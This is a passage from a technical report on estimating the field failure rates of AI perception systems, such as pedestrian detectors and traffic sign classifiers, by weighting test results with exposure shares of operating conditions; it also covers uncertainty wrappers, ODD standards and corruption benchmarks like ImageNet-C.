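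Suppose a test set contains 10,000 encounters from each of the three conditions, and the detector misses 1 person on clear days, 10 at night and 200 in fog. Weighting each miss by 2.4 for clear days, 0.54 for night and 0.06 for fog gives 2.4 + 5.4 + 12 = 19.8 weighted misses in 30,000, or a field rate of 6.6 × 10⁻⁴. The raw miss rate, 211 in 30,000, is more than ten times as high. For a route with twice as much fog, the engineers change only the weights, and the same tests give a rate of 1.06 × 10⁻³.

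*Mandoline* (2021) extends this approach to settings that have only unlabelled data. Users define slices of the data, such as "night" or "partly hidden pedestrian", and the method estimates the weights by comparing how often each occurs in the labelled test set and in the new data. For example, a developer could record a week of driving in a new city without marking where every pedestrian was. The resulting performance estimate will be biased if the slices leave out a difference that affects the detector, such as darker clothes in the new city.

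Large weights widen the uncertainty because a few tests have to stand for many encounters. With the number of tests unchanged, doubling a class's weight quadruples its contribution to the variance. Survey statisticians summarise the loss with the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i v_i\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}$$

where v_i is the weight of test i. *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World* (2026) uses this formula to detect when a small number of data points dominate a result. *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026), a paper on opinion surveys, expresses the same loss as a design effect. A design effect of 3 means that the weighted sample is only as precise as a random sample one third its size.

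The formula can be badly misleading for rare failures because it assumes that results vary equally in every class. The table compares the test set above with one recorded mostly in summer, which has 24,400 encounters on clear days, 5,500 at night and 100 in fog.

| Test set of 30,000 encounters | Effective sample size by the formula | Standard error of the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 in each condition | 14,900 | 15% |
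| Summer recordings | 27,700 | 45% |

The formula favours the summer recordings, but their estimate is three times as uncertain. Each fog encounter in the summer set has a weight of 6, and a single miss in fog moves the estimate by 30% of the true rate. The 100 fog encounters also have a 13% chance of containing no miss, which would make the estimate about 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, well under half the true rate. Engineers should therefore calculate the uncertainty from the number of tests and failures in each class. Wiesbrock likewise warns that re-weighting changes the significance of a test result, which engineers then have to recalculate.

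### Conditions with no tests

Weighting can't estimate the conditional failure rate for a class of conditions that has no tests. Without other evidence, that rate could be anything from 0 to 1. If the class's exposure share is u, it adds between 0 and u to the overall failure rate.

Suppose nobody had tested the detector in fog. Clear days and nights contribute 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, so the total could be anywhere from 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ to about 2 × 10⁻². Leaving fog out and rescaling the other two shares would give 2.65 × 10⁻⁴, which assumes that fog is no harder than the average of the other conditions. The true total is two and a half times that estimate.

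Even very rare conditions matter. If snow accounts for one encounter in 1,000 and has no tests, it adds up to 10⁻³ to the bound, more than the entire estimated rate of 6.6 × 10⁻⁴. Testing 300 encounters in snow without a miss would reduce snow's contribution to at most 10⁻⁵ at 95% confidence.

Engineers could instead argue that snow is no worse than fog, which would limit its contribution to 2 × 10⁻⁵, but they would need evidence for this. They could also exclude snow from the ODD, though this removes it from the sum only if the system reliably recognises snow and stops operating in it.

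### How fine the classes must be

The weighted sum is exact for any division into classes, but each conditional rate has to come from tests that resemble the conditions the system meets in service within that class. Suppose three quarters of night encounters happen on lit streets, where the detector misses 2 people in 10,000, and one quarter on unlit roads, where it misses 34 in 10,000. The average for night is then 1 in 1,000, as in the example. If the test team records only in a lit city centre, it will measure 2 in 10,000 for night and underestimate the total by 22%, even if it uses the correct exposure share for night.

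Splitting night into lit and unlit roads removes this error. Under Wiesbrock's uniformity hypothesis, engineers should keep splitting classes until the failure rate is likely to be equal for all samples from the same class. It then doesn't matter which examples testers choose from a class. The hypothesis adapts an older principle from conventional software testing, that any two test cases in a class should be equally suitable for revealing a given error. *More Agents, More Reliable?* similarly requires the cases within a class to be interchangeable in difficulty.

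Wiesbrock concedes that engineers can hardly achieve such a division systematically, and recommends making the model as fine as possible, since a rough approximation of the real conditions is better than none. But ten conditions with four levels each produce more than a million classes. Most would have no tests, and each untested class would add its exposure share to the upper bound. Splitting a class is worthwhile if the failure rates of the two parts differ noticeably and the testers can't guarantee a realistic mix of both. Methods that draw very small cells around single images face an extreme form of the same trade-off.

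Fogliato and colleagues form classes differently, grouping images by how likely the network is to be right instead of by how they look. This grouping generally did better in their experiments. Engineers could measure the exposure shares of these classes by running the network on unlabelled recordings from service. The approach suits classifiers better than pedestrian detectors, because a detector produces no box or confidence score for a person it misses completely.

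### Classes learned from data

Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering let an algorithm choose the classes. Their uncertainty wrapper is software that surrounds a perception model and estimates the probability that the model's current output is wrong. It uses a decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of questions, such as whether the pedestrian is more than 15 m away or whether it is raining heavily. Each endpoint, or leaf, is a condition class. The algorithm picks the questions that best separate correct outputs from wrong ones, and engineers can read the resulting tree.

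Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, built such a wrapper for a pedestrian detector in simulated German city traffic, with people up to 25 m from the car. They trained the tree on about 1.2 million data points with all kinds of weather equally represented, so that it could learn from rare conditions too. They set the failure bound for each leaf at 99.99% confidence, using about 400,000 separate data points with weather drawn from ten years of real observations. They used a further 400,000 for the evaluation.

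The separate data matter because a tree tends to create some leaves that contain few errors purely by luck. Bounds computed from the training data would make those leaves look more reliable than they are. The realistic weather matters because it gives each leaf approximately the mix of conditions that the class has in service. The fraction of data points in each leaf then also estimates its exposure share.

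A decision tree has abrupt boundaries, so the estimated uncertainty can jump when a pedestrian moves from 14.9 m to 15.1 m away. Gerber and colleagues compared decision trees with smoother methods: random forests, which average many trees, and fuzzy and soft trees, which let an input belong partly to several classes. The main measure was the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened. Unreliability is the part of the score caused by differences between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, and overconfidence is the part of unreliability caused by underestimating errors. Lower values are better for all three measures.

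| Method | Brier score | Unreliability | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.122 | 0.0007 | 0.0000007 |
| Random forest | 0.119 | 0.113 | 0.059 |
| Fuzzy decision tree | 0.136 | 0.123 | 0.076 |
| Soft decision tree | 0.162 | 0.162 | 0.107 |

The random forest has a slightly better overall score than the plain tree but is much more overconfident. The plain tree is clearly better for estimating a failure rate, because underestimated rates make the sum over classes too low and smooth transitions do not improve it. The detector was far from safety-critical quality, since the reported variance implies that at least 28% of its outputs were wrong.

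Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, applied an uncertainty wrapper to traffic sign recognition. They added nine kinds of disturbance, including rain, haze, motion blur and a dirty lens, to 1,307 series of photographs taken as a car approached a sign. For calibration and testing, they drew the combinations of disturbances from 2.7 million realistic settings based on German weather records and road maps. They limited the decision tree to a depth of eight, merged leaves until each contained at least 200 calibration samples, and then calculated bounds at 99.9% confidence.

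These choices limit how low an error rate a leaf can demonstrate. Even if all 200 samples are correct, the 99.9% upper bound on the error rate is about 3.4%. The samples are also not independent. Each series appears in 28 altered versions, with ten successive images from each version, so all 200 images in a leaf could in principle show the same sign.

The researchers also built a version that combines successive images by majority vote and gives the tree extra information, such as how many earlier outputs agree with the current result. The Brier score fell from 0.066 for the original wrapper on single images to 0.036. The lowest error bound, 0.72%, applied to 66% of cases. This bound is useful for deciding when a car should be cautious, but it is far above the error rates that safety-critical functions need.

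*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) uses decision trees to adjust the limits of an automated parking system's ODD from operating data. Moving a limit changes the exposure shares of the remaining conditions, so engineers would have to recalculate the weighted sum each time.

### When an average hides a bad rate

A low overall failure rate can hide a high rate for a particular group of people. Wiesbrock gives the example of a train that is allowed to miss at most one in 10⁸ people on the track. Its detector misses people with light skin once in 10¹⁰ cases and people with dark skin twice in 10⁸ cases. If both groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly one in 10⁸, and the system appears to meet the requirement. But it misses people with dark skin 200 times as often as people with light skin, and twice as often as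 the limit allows. Wiesbrock considers this incompatible with ethical standards and with the German constitution, which forbids disadvantaging people because of their race or origin.

He solves this by applying the limit to each group separately. For each skin colour, engineers calculate the weighted sum using that group's own exposure shares, so the result reflects the weather, lighting and surroundings in which those people appear. If one group works on the track mostly at night, its night share has to be higher.

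The same reasoning applies to weather. The detector in the three-condition example would meet a limit of one miss in 1,000 encounters, even though it misses one person in 50 in fog. An additional limit for fog would require the developers to improve the detector or exclude fog from its ODD.

Setting a separate limit for each group requires more evidence, because each group needs its own 300 million failure-free encounters. If a group makes up 5% of the people on the track, ordinary operation would need 6 billion encounters to include that many with the group, so engineers would have to test it deliberately. A good system also becomes more likely to fail a test by chance. If its true failure rate is a tenth of the limit in every group, it passes separate zero-failure tests for 20 groups about once in 400 attempts.

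Engineers also have to choose the groups before they see the results. If they divide the data finely enough, any detector that sometimes fails will exceed the limit in some class, because the people it missed form a class with a failure rate of 100%. Engineers have to use law, ethics and knowledge of the hazards to decide which groups need their own limits. Neyman's rule doesn't ensure enough tests for these groups, since it allocates few tests to a class with a small exposure share. Morikawa and colleagues therefore recommend setting a minimum number of tests for every group and reporting the number of tests and the uncertainty for each.

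## Data on operating conditions

The weighted sum requires an exposure share for each condition class. Detector testing cannot provide these shares, so engineers have to take them from data about the places where the machine will work. Because meteorologists, map makers and traffic researchers collect such data for their own purposes, the figures rarely match the condition classes or the unit of the failure rate.

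### What engineers need to know

Which conditions matter depends on the sensor. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Yan and Bengtsson, 2026) compares sensors for detecting obstacles where roads cross railway lines. Cameras perform worse in rain, snow and darkness. Radar works much better in fog and rain, but can merge two objects that are close together. Weather hardly affects inductive loops, which are coils of wire buried in the crossing, but they detect only metal and so miss pedestrians. Estimating how often a camera fails therefore requires data on how often it is rainy or dark, while the same estimate for a loop requires the fraction of people who cross on foot.

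For a camera, engineers also need the sun's angle, the type of road or track and the machine's speed. *Robustness testing of AI systems* (2021) adds the state of the equipment, since traffic signs may be twisted, damaged or partly hidden, and cameras wear out and get dirty. The paper contrasts these conditions with those of biometric checks at borders, which operators can largely standardise.

The number of encounters per hour depends on what counts as an object. A detector at a level crossing should report people, animals, vehicles and fallen rocks, but ignore newspapers, cardboard boxes and falling snow. Yan and Bengtsson note that the rules may differ between countries, and that draft Swedish regulations require reliable detection of a human-sized object. Accident statistics do not give the number of encounters, because they leave out people who got off the track in time.

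People's appearance also matters, and it varies with the other conditions. They carry umbrellas in the rain and wear dark coats in winter, when the days are short.

### Hours of the year and hours of operation

Weather services report how often a condition occurs over the year. A failure rate needs to know how often the machine meets that condition while it is working. If the rate is per encounter, the exposure share of condition k is

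$$w_k = \frac{h_k\,a_k\,e_k}{\sum_j h_j\,a_j\,e_j}$$

where h_k is the fraction of the year's hours with condition k, a_k is the average number of machines in service during those hours, and e_k is the number of encounters per machine and hour.

Suppose a region has fog during 8% of the hours between 5 and 9 in the morning and 0.8% of all other hours, which comes to 2% of the year. A commuter railway that runs half its train-hours in that morning window is in fog for 4.4% of its operating time. A delivery service that works from 10 in the morning to 6 in the evening is in fog for only 0.8%. If half as many people walk near the railway in fog as in clear weather, about 2.2% of the railway's encounters with pedestrians happen in fog. This is close to the 2% figure for the whole year only because the railway's extra running time in fog is roughly offset by the drop in pedestrians.

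Operators also respond to the weather. Drivers postpone trips when it snows, and railways cancel trains in storms. Cars slow down in fog, so fog accounts for a smaller share of kilometres driven than of hours driven.

### Where the figures come from

Weather services have decades of observations of temperature, rainfall, wind and visibility. However, a weather station may be many kilometres from a road and miss fog on it. Hourly rainfall totals don't show short cloudbursts, and no station measures the spray behind a lorry or the water on a camera lens.

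Maps show where roads and tracks run, but they can be incomplete or wrong. OpenStreetMap, which volunteers maintain, has a smoothness rating for fewer than one in ten road segments in Germany, according to *StreetSurfaceVis* (2024). The researchers compared the map's surface labels with street photographs, using 100 images for each of 18 combinations of surface and quality. The surface type was right for 69% of the images, and the quality rating was also right for 55% of those (about 38% of the total). Many errors occurred because the map did not separate a road from the cycle path or footway beside it. Since the researchers sampled every combination equally, these percentages are not accuracy rates for the whole road network.

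Temporary conditions are harder to map. *Deep Neural Network Based Roadwork Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared roadworks found on the streets of Berlin with the city's official online map. The map listed all but two, though none of the entries matched the actual location. Some were half a block away, and others marked a whole stretch of motorway when only part was closed. On one street, the researchers detected roadworks in November 2024 that did not appear on the map until late April 2025. An exposure share based on this map would be too high in some places and too low in others.

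The sun's position, by contrast, follows from a formula. Its height h above the horizon is given by

$$\sin h = \sin\varphi\,\sin\delta + \cos\varphi\,\cos\delta\,\cos H$$

where φ is the latitude, δ is the sun's angle north or south of the equator on that date, and H is the time before or after solar noon, at 15° per hour. At 52° north, roughly the latitude of Berlin, the sun stands 9° above the horizon an hour after sunrise at the equinox, and almost due east. A commuter who drives east in the morning and west in the evening can face a low sun on both trips. A commuter who lives at the other end of the same road has it behind them both times. The formula does not show whether clouds, trees or buildings block the sun, so the frequency of glare also depends on weather records and on maps that include heights.

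Recordings of ordinary traffic, often called naturalistic driving data, show speeds, distances and manoeuvres that maps and weather records lack. Researchers usually make these recordings at a few sites or from a few vehicles.

Fleet logs are the only source that records actual operation. They contain the time, position and speed for each trip, and engineers can add the weather afterwards. But the logs cover the present fleet, and the future fleet may run on different routes and at different hours. If the pedestrian count comes from the perception system, it will also be too low where the system performs badly. A detector that misses 20% of people in fog will log 80 encounters for every 100 that took place, which makes foggy encounters look rarer than they are.

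Experts often have to estimate the state of the sensor. Dirt builds up between cleanings, and condensation forms when a cold lens meets warm, moist air, for example when a train enters a tunnel in winter. Workshop records may show how often staff cleaned or replaced a camera, but not how many hours it ran with a dirty lens. Experts should therefore give a range, and engineers should calculate the failure rate for both ends.

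Effort should go into accurately estimating the shares of conditions in which the detector performs much worse than usual. If a detector performs equally well on asphalt and concrete, for example, an unreliable map of road surfaces has little effect on the estimated failure rate.

### Why separate frequencies are not enough

Suppose a train runs in darkness for 30% of its operating time and in rain for 10%, and its camera lens is wet for 5%. If these conditions were independent, all three would coincide 0.15% of the time. But the lens usually gets wet from rain. If the lens is wet only when it rains, and rain is equally common by day and by night, the three coincide 1.5% of the time, ten times as often.

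With the same separate frequencies, all three conditions could coincide for anywhere from zero to 5% of the operating time. The share would be zero if the lens were wet only by day, and 5% if the lens were wet only on rainy nights. If encounters are spread evenly over the operating time and the detector misses one person in 20 when all three conditions coincide, this combination adds 0.75 misses per 10,000 encounters if the three conditions are independent, and 7.5 if only rain wets the lens.

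The frequency of every combination of conditions can rarely be measured directly. Eight factors with five levels each have 40 separate frequencies but 390,625 combinations, most of which would not occur even once in a year of recordings. Engineers can reduce the problem by copying whole situations from existing records or by modelling how the factors depend on each other.

### Realistic image defects for traffic signs

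In *Increasing Trust in Data-Driven Model Validation*, Jöckel and Kläs (2019) of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering introduced a framework that adds defects to existing photographs, and applied it to a program that classifies German traffic signs. The framework uses conditional probabilities and what is known about the situation, and it treats defects of the object, its surroundings and the sensor separately.

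Groß and colleagues used a version of this framework to test their uncertainty wrapper. Each of their 2.7 million settings combines historical German weather data with a street location from OpenStreetMap. Because rain and wind come from the same record, they occur together as often as they did in reality, and their relationship doesn't have to be modeled.

Each setting determines how strongly nine defects appear in an image: rain, darkness, haze, natural backlight, artificial backlight, dirt on the sign, dirt on the lens, a steamed-up lens and motion blur. The technique for drawing these defects comes from *Safe Traffic Sign Recognition through Data Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicles Software* by Jöckel, Kläs and Martínez-Fernández, which covered seven defects, leaving out haze and including only one kind of backlight.

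For most defects, the software creates an opacity layer that marks which pixels the defect affects and how strongly, and a colour layer that contains the new colour. It then blends the colours into the photograph, weighting each pixel by its opacity. Motion blur needs no new content, so the software blends the photograph with a shrunken copy of itself, which produces a zoom effect.

The rain streaks and dirt that Jöckel and colleagues generate depend on the situation. More rain produces more streaks and makes them longer and thicker. Their slant depends on the wind and the car's direction of travel. One example combines 11.1 mm of rain per hour with almost no wind, and another combines 33.3 mm per hour with wind at 26.1 m/s. The colour of the dirt on a sign depends on whether the sign stands in a forest or a city. Jöckel and colleagues generate new streaks and dirt patterns for every image,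 because a network could otherwise learn to recognise a fixed pattern.

Defects also change each other's appearance. In a blog post about the framework, Jöckel and Seifert give the example of a dirty sign at night. Headlights make the reflective sign bright against a dark background, but the dirty patches reflect less. The software therefore separates the sign from the background and keeps a mask of the parts that still reflect. A steamed-up lens normally brightens the picture, but less so in the dark. The software also has to add rain before dirt on the lens, because the dirt is closer to the camera and would otherwise appear behind the raindrops.

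Groß and colleagues divided the photographs into 522 series of images for training, 392 for calibration and 392 for testing. They gave the training images each defect at low, medium and high intensity, regardless of how often it occurs, so that rare defects were well represented. For calibration and testing, they instead drew at random from the 2.7 million settings. Each setting applied to a whole series, since the weather does not change between two images of the same sign. Only motion blur and artificial backlight could vary from image to image.

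Because the test settings occur in realistic proportions, the classifier's 8.3% error rate on the test images is an estimate for driving in Germany and needs no further weighting. The estimate depends on several assumptions. Weather records do not cover dirt on lenses or signs, so its frequency has to come from another source. OpenStreetMap shows where roads are but not how many cars use them, so choosing streets at random would give a farm track the same weight as a busy junction. The original photographs are not labelled for weather or light, and some may already have had defects before the software added more.

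The test also used only a small part of the collection, about 11,000 draws (28 settings for each of the 392 series). A combination of conditions that occurs once in 10,000 situations has a one in three chance of not appearing among them. Engineers could instead calculate exposure shares from the full collection and then test the rare classes separately.

### Modelling how conditions depend on each other

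Wiesbrock uses the second approach for automatic trains, with a probabilistically extended ontology. An ontology is a structured list of the things that can occur in an environment, their properties and the relations between them. His extension adds the frequency of each property and a short description of how the properties depend on each other. An algorithm then calculates the probability of every combination of properties.

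The first step is to list the factors and divide each into classes. For weather, Wiesbrock starts with rainfall, visibility, wind and the position of the sun. Some of these have a common cause. Snow tends to coincide with a low sun because both are typical of winter, and fog is more likely in the morning and evening. He therefore adds season, time of day and temperature to the model.

In the second step, engineers enter how often each class occurs, ignoring all connections. Each season has a frequency of 25%. Wind speeds in Germany follow a Weibull distribution, a standard curve with two parameters, so the software can calculate the frequency of "strong wind" from the range of speeds in that class. If engineers later split the class, the software recalculates the frequencies.

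The third step is to state the dependencies between conditions. A logical dependency rules out a combination of conditions, such as snow in warm weather. Suppose it snows 3% of the time and is cold 20% of the time. Treating snow and cold as independent would imply that it snows in weather that is not cold 2.4% of the time, which is most of the snow. With the rule, all the snow falls in cold weather, so the probability of snow when it is cold is 15%.

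A functional dependency describes a tendency. Temperature over the day roughly follows a curve F(t) that rises until midday and then falls. The algorithm looks for a joint distribution π of time and temperature that stays as close as possible to this curve:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \sum_{t,T} |T-F(t)|\;\pi(t,T)$$

Any distribution considered must reproduce the known frequencies of times and temperatures. This is an optimal transport problem, originally the question of how to move material from one set of places to another at the lowest cost. Here the quantity to minimize is the distance from the curve.

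Real factors are less closely connected than in this solution, so engineers can add noise. For ordered classes numbered i and j, the algorithm starts with weights of exp(−β(i − j)²), which favour matching classes. It then rescales the rows and columns until their totals match the original frequencies. The factors are independent when β is zero and become more closely connected as β increases.

The table applies this method to the camera with the wet lens. Rain occurs 10% of the time, a wet lens 5%, and darkness 30%. Darkness is independent of the other two. The last column again assumes that the detector misses one person in 20 when all three conditions coincide.

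| Strength of the connection | Rain and wet lens | Rain, wet lens and darkness | Misses added per 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 0.15% | 0.75 |
| β = 1 | 2.0% | 0.6% | 3.0 |
| β = 2 | 3.9% | 1.2% | 5.9 |
| No noise | 5.0% | 1.5% | 7.5 |

The separate frequencies are identical in every row, so engineers cannot tell which row is right by analysing weather records and cleaning logs separately. Wiesbrock suggests checking the dependencies against data with correlation tests, which requires some recordings of both factors together. The method still needs much less joint data than a count of every combination.

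In the fourth step, the software turns the result into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probabilities for each factor depend on the factors that point to it. In the example with β = 1, the network would store a 20% probability of a wet lens when it rains and 3.3% when it is dry. Engineers could enter these probabilities by hand in a small network, but in a large one they would have to revise many tables for every new class.

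The last step is to draw test cases. The software picks causes before effects, for example the season before the temperature and the temperature before the rainfall. It likewise chooses the type of railway line before drawing between three and seven sections of track, each with a length, a curvature and a direction. High-speed lines tend to get long, straight sections. At first, the test case contains only classes, such as "short, curved, left". The software then draws a specific length and radius from the range each class covers, and a simulator can turn the result into images.

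Wiesbrock reports only exploratory use of the method, in a research project on testing obstacle detection for trains. Many of the frequencies in his example are placeholders. For instance, he assumes that signals are equally likely at any distance and that cars do not slow down as they approach a crossing. His weather frequencies are annual averages for Germany, which would suit a train that runs around the clock but not one that runs mainly at rush hour. An engineer can correct this by adding the timetable to the model as another factor.

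### Deriving the permitted conditions from recordings

The method that Christensen and colleagues developed in 2026 starts from recorded data and produces an ODD instead of an operational profile. Each record is a point whose coordinates are measured quantities, such as altitude, speed and visibility. The method surrounds each point with a bell-shaped function α_i, which equals 1 at the point and falls towards zero with distance. It then combines these functions into a single measure of how well a new condition x fits the records:

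$$\alpha(x) = 1-\prod_{i}\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

If two nearby records each contribute 0.5, the combined value is 0.75. A condition belongs to the ODD if its value reaches a threshold. Developers use held-out records to set the threshold so that the ODD wrongly excludes no more than a documented share of permitted conditions.

Some records may describe conditions outside the ODD. If the combined value at such a point is too high, the algorithm narrows the function that contributes most to it, and repeats this step until every excluded point is safely below the threshold. Drawing the smallest convex envelope around all the permitted records would be simpler, but the envelope could include combinations between those records that the system cannot handle. The algorithm also gives the same result regardless of the order of the records, which helps when an authority has to check it.

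The method captures connections between factors that experts may overlook, and a monitor in the machine can use the result to recognise unfamiliar conditions. It does not supply exposure shares, because the boundary does not reflect how often each condition was recorded. Engineers could make a first estimate of the shares from the counts that Christensen and colleagues keep, but only if the recordings are a representative sample of operation.

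### What standards supply

Standards for describing an operational design domain (ODD) provide a common vocabulary. ISO 34503, for automated road vehicles, organises conditions into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and moving objects. These categories help engineers avoid overlooking a condition, and they can serve as condition classes. The German specification DIN DKE SPEC 99004 also deals with ODDs. A general standard cannot give the frequency of each condition, because frequencies differ from one city or railway line to the next.

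ISO 34503 distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes the target domain as the real conditions that a system may encounter. These can include conditions outside the ODD, where the developer has to ensure that the system switches off. Exposure data have to cover those conditions too, in case the system fails to recognise them.

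Cappi and colleagues apply these ideas to a camera that detects runways during landing. Their ODD sets ranges for six quantities. For example, the aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from its aiming point, descends at an angle between 2.2° and 3.8°, and is tilted sideways by at most 10°. Real approaches cluster around the middle of these ranges, so test images spread evenly over them would contain far too many steep or tilted approaches. ED-324/ARP6983, an aviation standard for machine learning then still in preparation, allows developers to specify a distribution as well as a range. Cappi and colleagues note that this distribution can depend on the airport, since the weather in Toulouse differs from that in Montreal.

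ISO 26262, the standard for hazards caused by malfunctions in cars, takes into account how often driving situations occur. Developers assign each situation to an exposure class and combine the class with the severity of the possible harm and the driver's ability to prevent it. The result determines how strict the development process has to be.

| Exposure class | Share of operating time | Or how often the situation arises |
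|---|---|---|
| E1, very low | Not specified | Less than once a year for most drivers |
| E2, low | Below 1% | A few times a year |
| E3, medium | 1% to 10% | Once a month or more |
| E4, high | Above 10% | On almost every trip |

These classes are too broad for estimating a failure rate. In the three-condition example, fog accounts for 2% of encounters, which is E3. If an engineer knew only that its share was between 1% and 10%, the overall miss rate could be anything from 4.6 to 22.5 per 10,000 encounters. The class also depends on how narrowly the developer defines the situation. Night driving at 20% of operating time is E4, but if the developer divides it into 25 kinds of night road, they average 0.8% each, which is E2. The weighted sum does not have this problem, because the shares of the 25 parts still add up to 20%.

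### Unrepresentative recordings and change over time

A large dataset can still be a poor sample. HighD contains drone videos of thousands of vehicles on German motorways. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) used it to estimate how often cars drive at different speeds, as an input for predicting collisions. Of the driving between 80 and 180 km/h, 64% was at 100 to 130 km/h.

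Oboril and colleagues then checked whether the speed distribution had converged, meaning that further recordings would no longer change it much. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 30% of cars in one recording and 18% in another drive below 100 km/h, the gap at that speed is 12 percentage points. The distribution still changed considerably with each added recording, so they concluded that HighD does not adequately represent driving on German motorways.

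Precision depends more on the number of recordings than on the number of vehicles, because vehicles in the same video share the same road, traffic and speed limit. Suppose the share of cars above 130 km/h varies between recordings with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. Ten recordings then give a standard error of about 1.9 points, whether each contains 1,000 vehicles or 10,000. Reducing it would require recordings from more sites and times of day. Drone footage would still provide little data about speeds on rainy nights, because the cameras work best in daylight and dry weather.

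When data are limited, Oboril and colleagues recommend a simpler model with fewer, broader speed ranges, or without separate classes for day and night. The shares of broad classes are easier to estimate, but the conditional failure rates then depend more on the mix of tests within each class. Another option is to assume the worst where data are missing, for instance that every undetected vehicle is standing still. This gives a cautious estimate but exaggerates how common dangerous situations are.

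HighD also records human drivers. Oboril and colleagues point out that an automated car may behave quite differently and get into more or fewer dangerous situations. For example, other cars will cut in more often if it keeps a longer distance from the vehicle ahead. How often a car meets dangerous situations therefore depends partly on the system, and engineers can measure that part only once the system is driving, or in a simulation that models how other drivers react.

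Exposure shares also go out of date as operators add routes and night services, cities rebuild junctions, and lenses become scratched. Re-weighting old test results can correct for a new mix of known conditions, but not for new kinds of object, such as electric scooters when they first appeared on city streets.

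## What robustness scores say about failure rates

A robustness score summarises how much a network's performance drops when artificial fog, snow or noise is added to images. Developers who have few recordings of bad weather can alter images they already have, and the existing labels still apply because the objects stay the same. The scores cover conditions that seldom occur on a test drive, but most don't account for how often those conditions occur in service, which the failure rate depends on. Artificial fog may also affect a network differently from real fog.

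### How a corruption benchmark works

Most later benchmarks follow the design of ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. They took the test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs of objects, and altered them in 15 ways, which they called corruptions.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
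| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each corruption has five severity levels, so every photograph has 75 disturbed versions. The score for corruption c adds up the network's error rates at the five levels and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

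The overall score is the average over the 15 corruptions. A network with a score of 60% makes about 60% as many errors on the corrupted images as AlexNet does.

Other scores compare a network's accuracy on corrupted images with its accuracy on clean ones. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici divide the first by the second in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) and subtract one from the other in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021). Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues also report each network's worst result on any single corruption in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025).

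### Why the score is not a failure rate

A benchmark's designers choose how much each image corruption counts toward the score. In ImageNet-C, noise and blur account for 7 of the 15 corruptions and therefore 47% of the score, even if the camera being assessed never produces a blurred image. Fog counts for one fifteenth, however often it occurs where the system operates. Darkness has no weight because the brightness corruption makes images lighter.

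Designers choose the severities too. Agnihotri and colleagues tested only level 3 because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. That choice is sensible for separating good networks from poor ones, but it isn't based on how thick fog usually is. Dividing by AlexNet's errors also makes the score a ratio rather than a number of errors per image.

The choice of weights can change which of two detectors ranks higher. In the table below, Detector A is the pedestrian detector from the earlier three-condition example, and Detector B performs better in fog.

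| Condition | Exposure share | Detector A, misses per encounter | Detector B, misses per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.80 | 10⁻⁴ | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Night | 0.18 | 10⁻³ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Fog | 0.02 | 2 × 10⁻² | 10⁻² |
| Unweighted mean | | 0.0070 | 0.0041 |
| Field rate | | 6.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.11 × 10⁻³ |

Detector B has the better unweighted mean, but in service it would miss 1.7 times as many people. The unweighted mean gives fog a third of the weight, although fog makes up only 2% of encounters. If fog replaced some of the clear days, B would be safer once fog exceeded about 6% of encounters. Which detector is safer therefore depends on how foggy the route is.

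Scores that compare a detector with itself can mislead even more. From clear days to fog, A's miss rate rises 200-fold and B's only 12.5-fold. B looks robust partly because its miss rate on clear days is already eight times A's. Ratios of accuracy have the opposite weakness because they make large increases in rare failures look small. A detects 99.99% of people on clear days and 98% in fog, so it keeps 98% of its accuracy even though it becomes 200 times as likely to miss someone.

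### Corruptions that measure the same thing

Adding more corruptions doesn't necessarily make a benchmark broader. Laugros and colleagues measured how much two corruptions overlap by training one copy of a network on images with corruption a and another on images with corruption b. Let g(a→b) be the improvement in robustness against b that results from training on a. The overlap is then

$$O_{a,b} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{g(a\to b)}{g(b\to b)}+\frac{g(b\to a)}{g(a\to a)}\right)\right\}$$

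The overlap between two corruptions is 1 if training on one helps just as much against the other, and 0 if it doesn't help at all in either direction. In ImageNet-C, the three kinds of noise overlapped strongly, and noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression also overlapped with one another. All of these damage fine texture, so a network that handles damaged texture well gets credit for the same ability several times.

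Laugros and colleagues added two corruptions that ImageNet-C does not cover, a plain border around the image and a plain square that hides part of it. The table shows their effect on a standard network and on three versions trained to be more robust. The figures are error scores relative to AlexNet, so lower is better.

| Training method | Noise, blur and pixelation (8 corruptions) | Other ImageNet-C corruptions (7) | Border | Hidden square |
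|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

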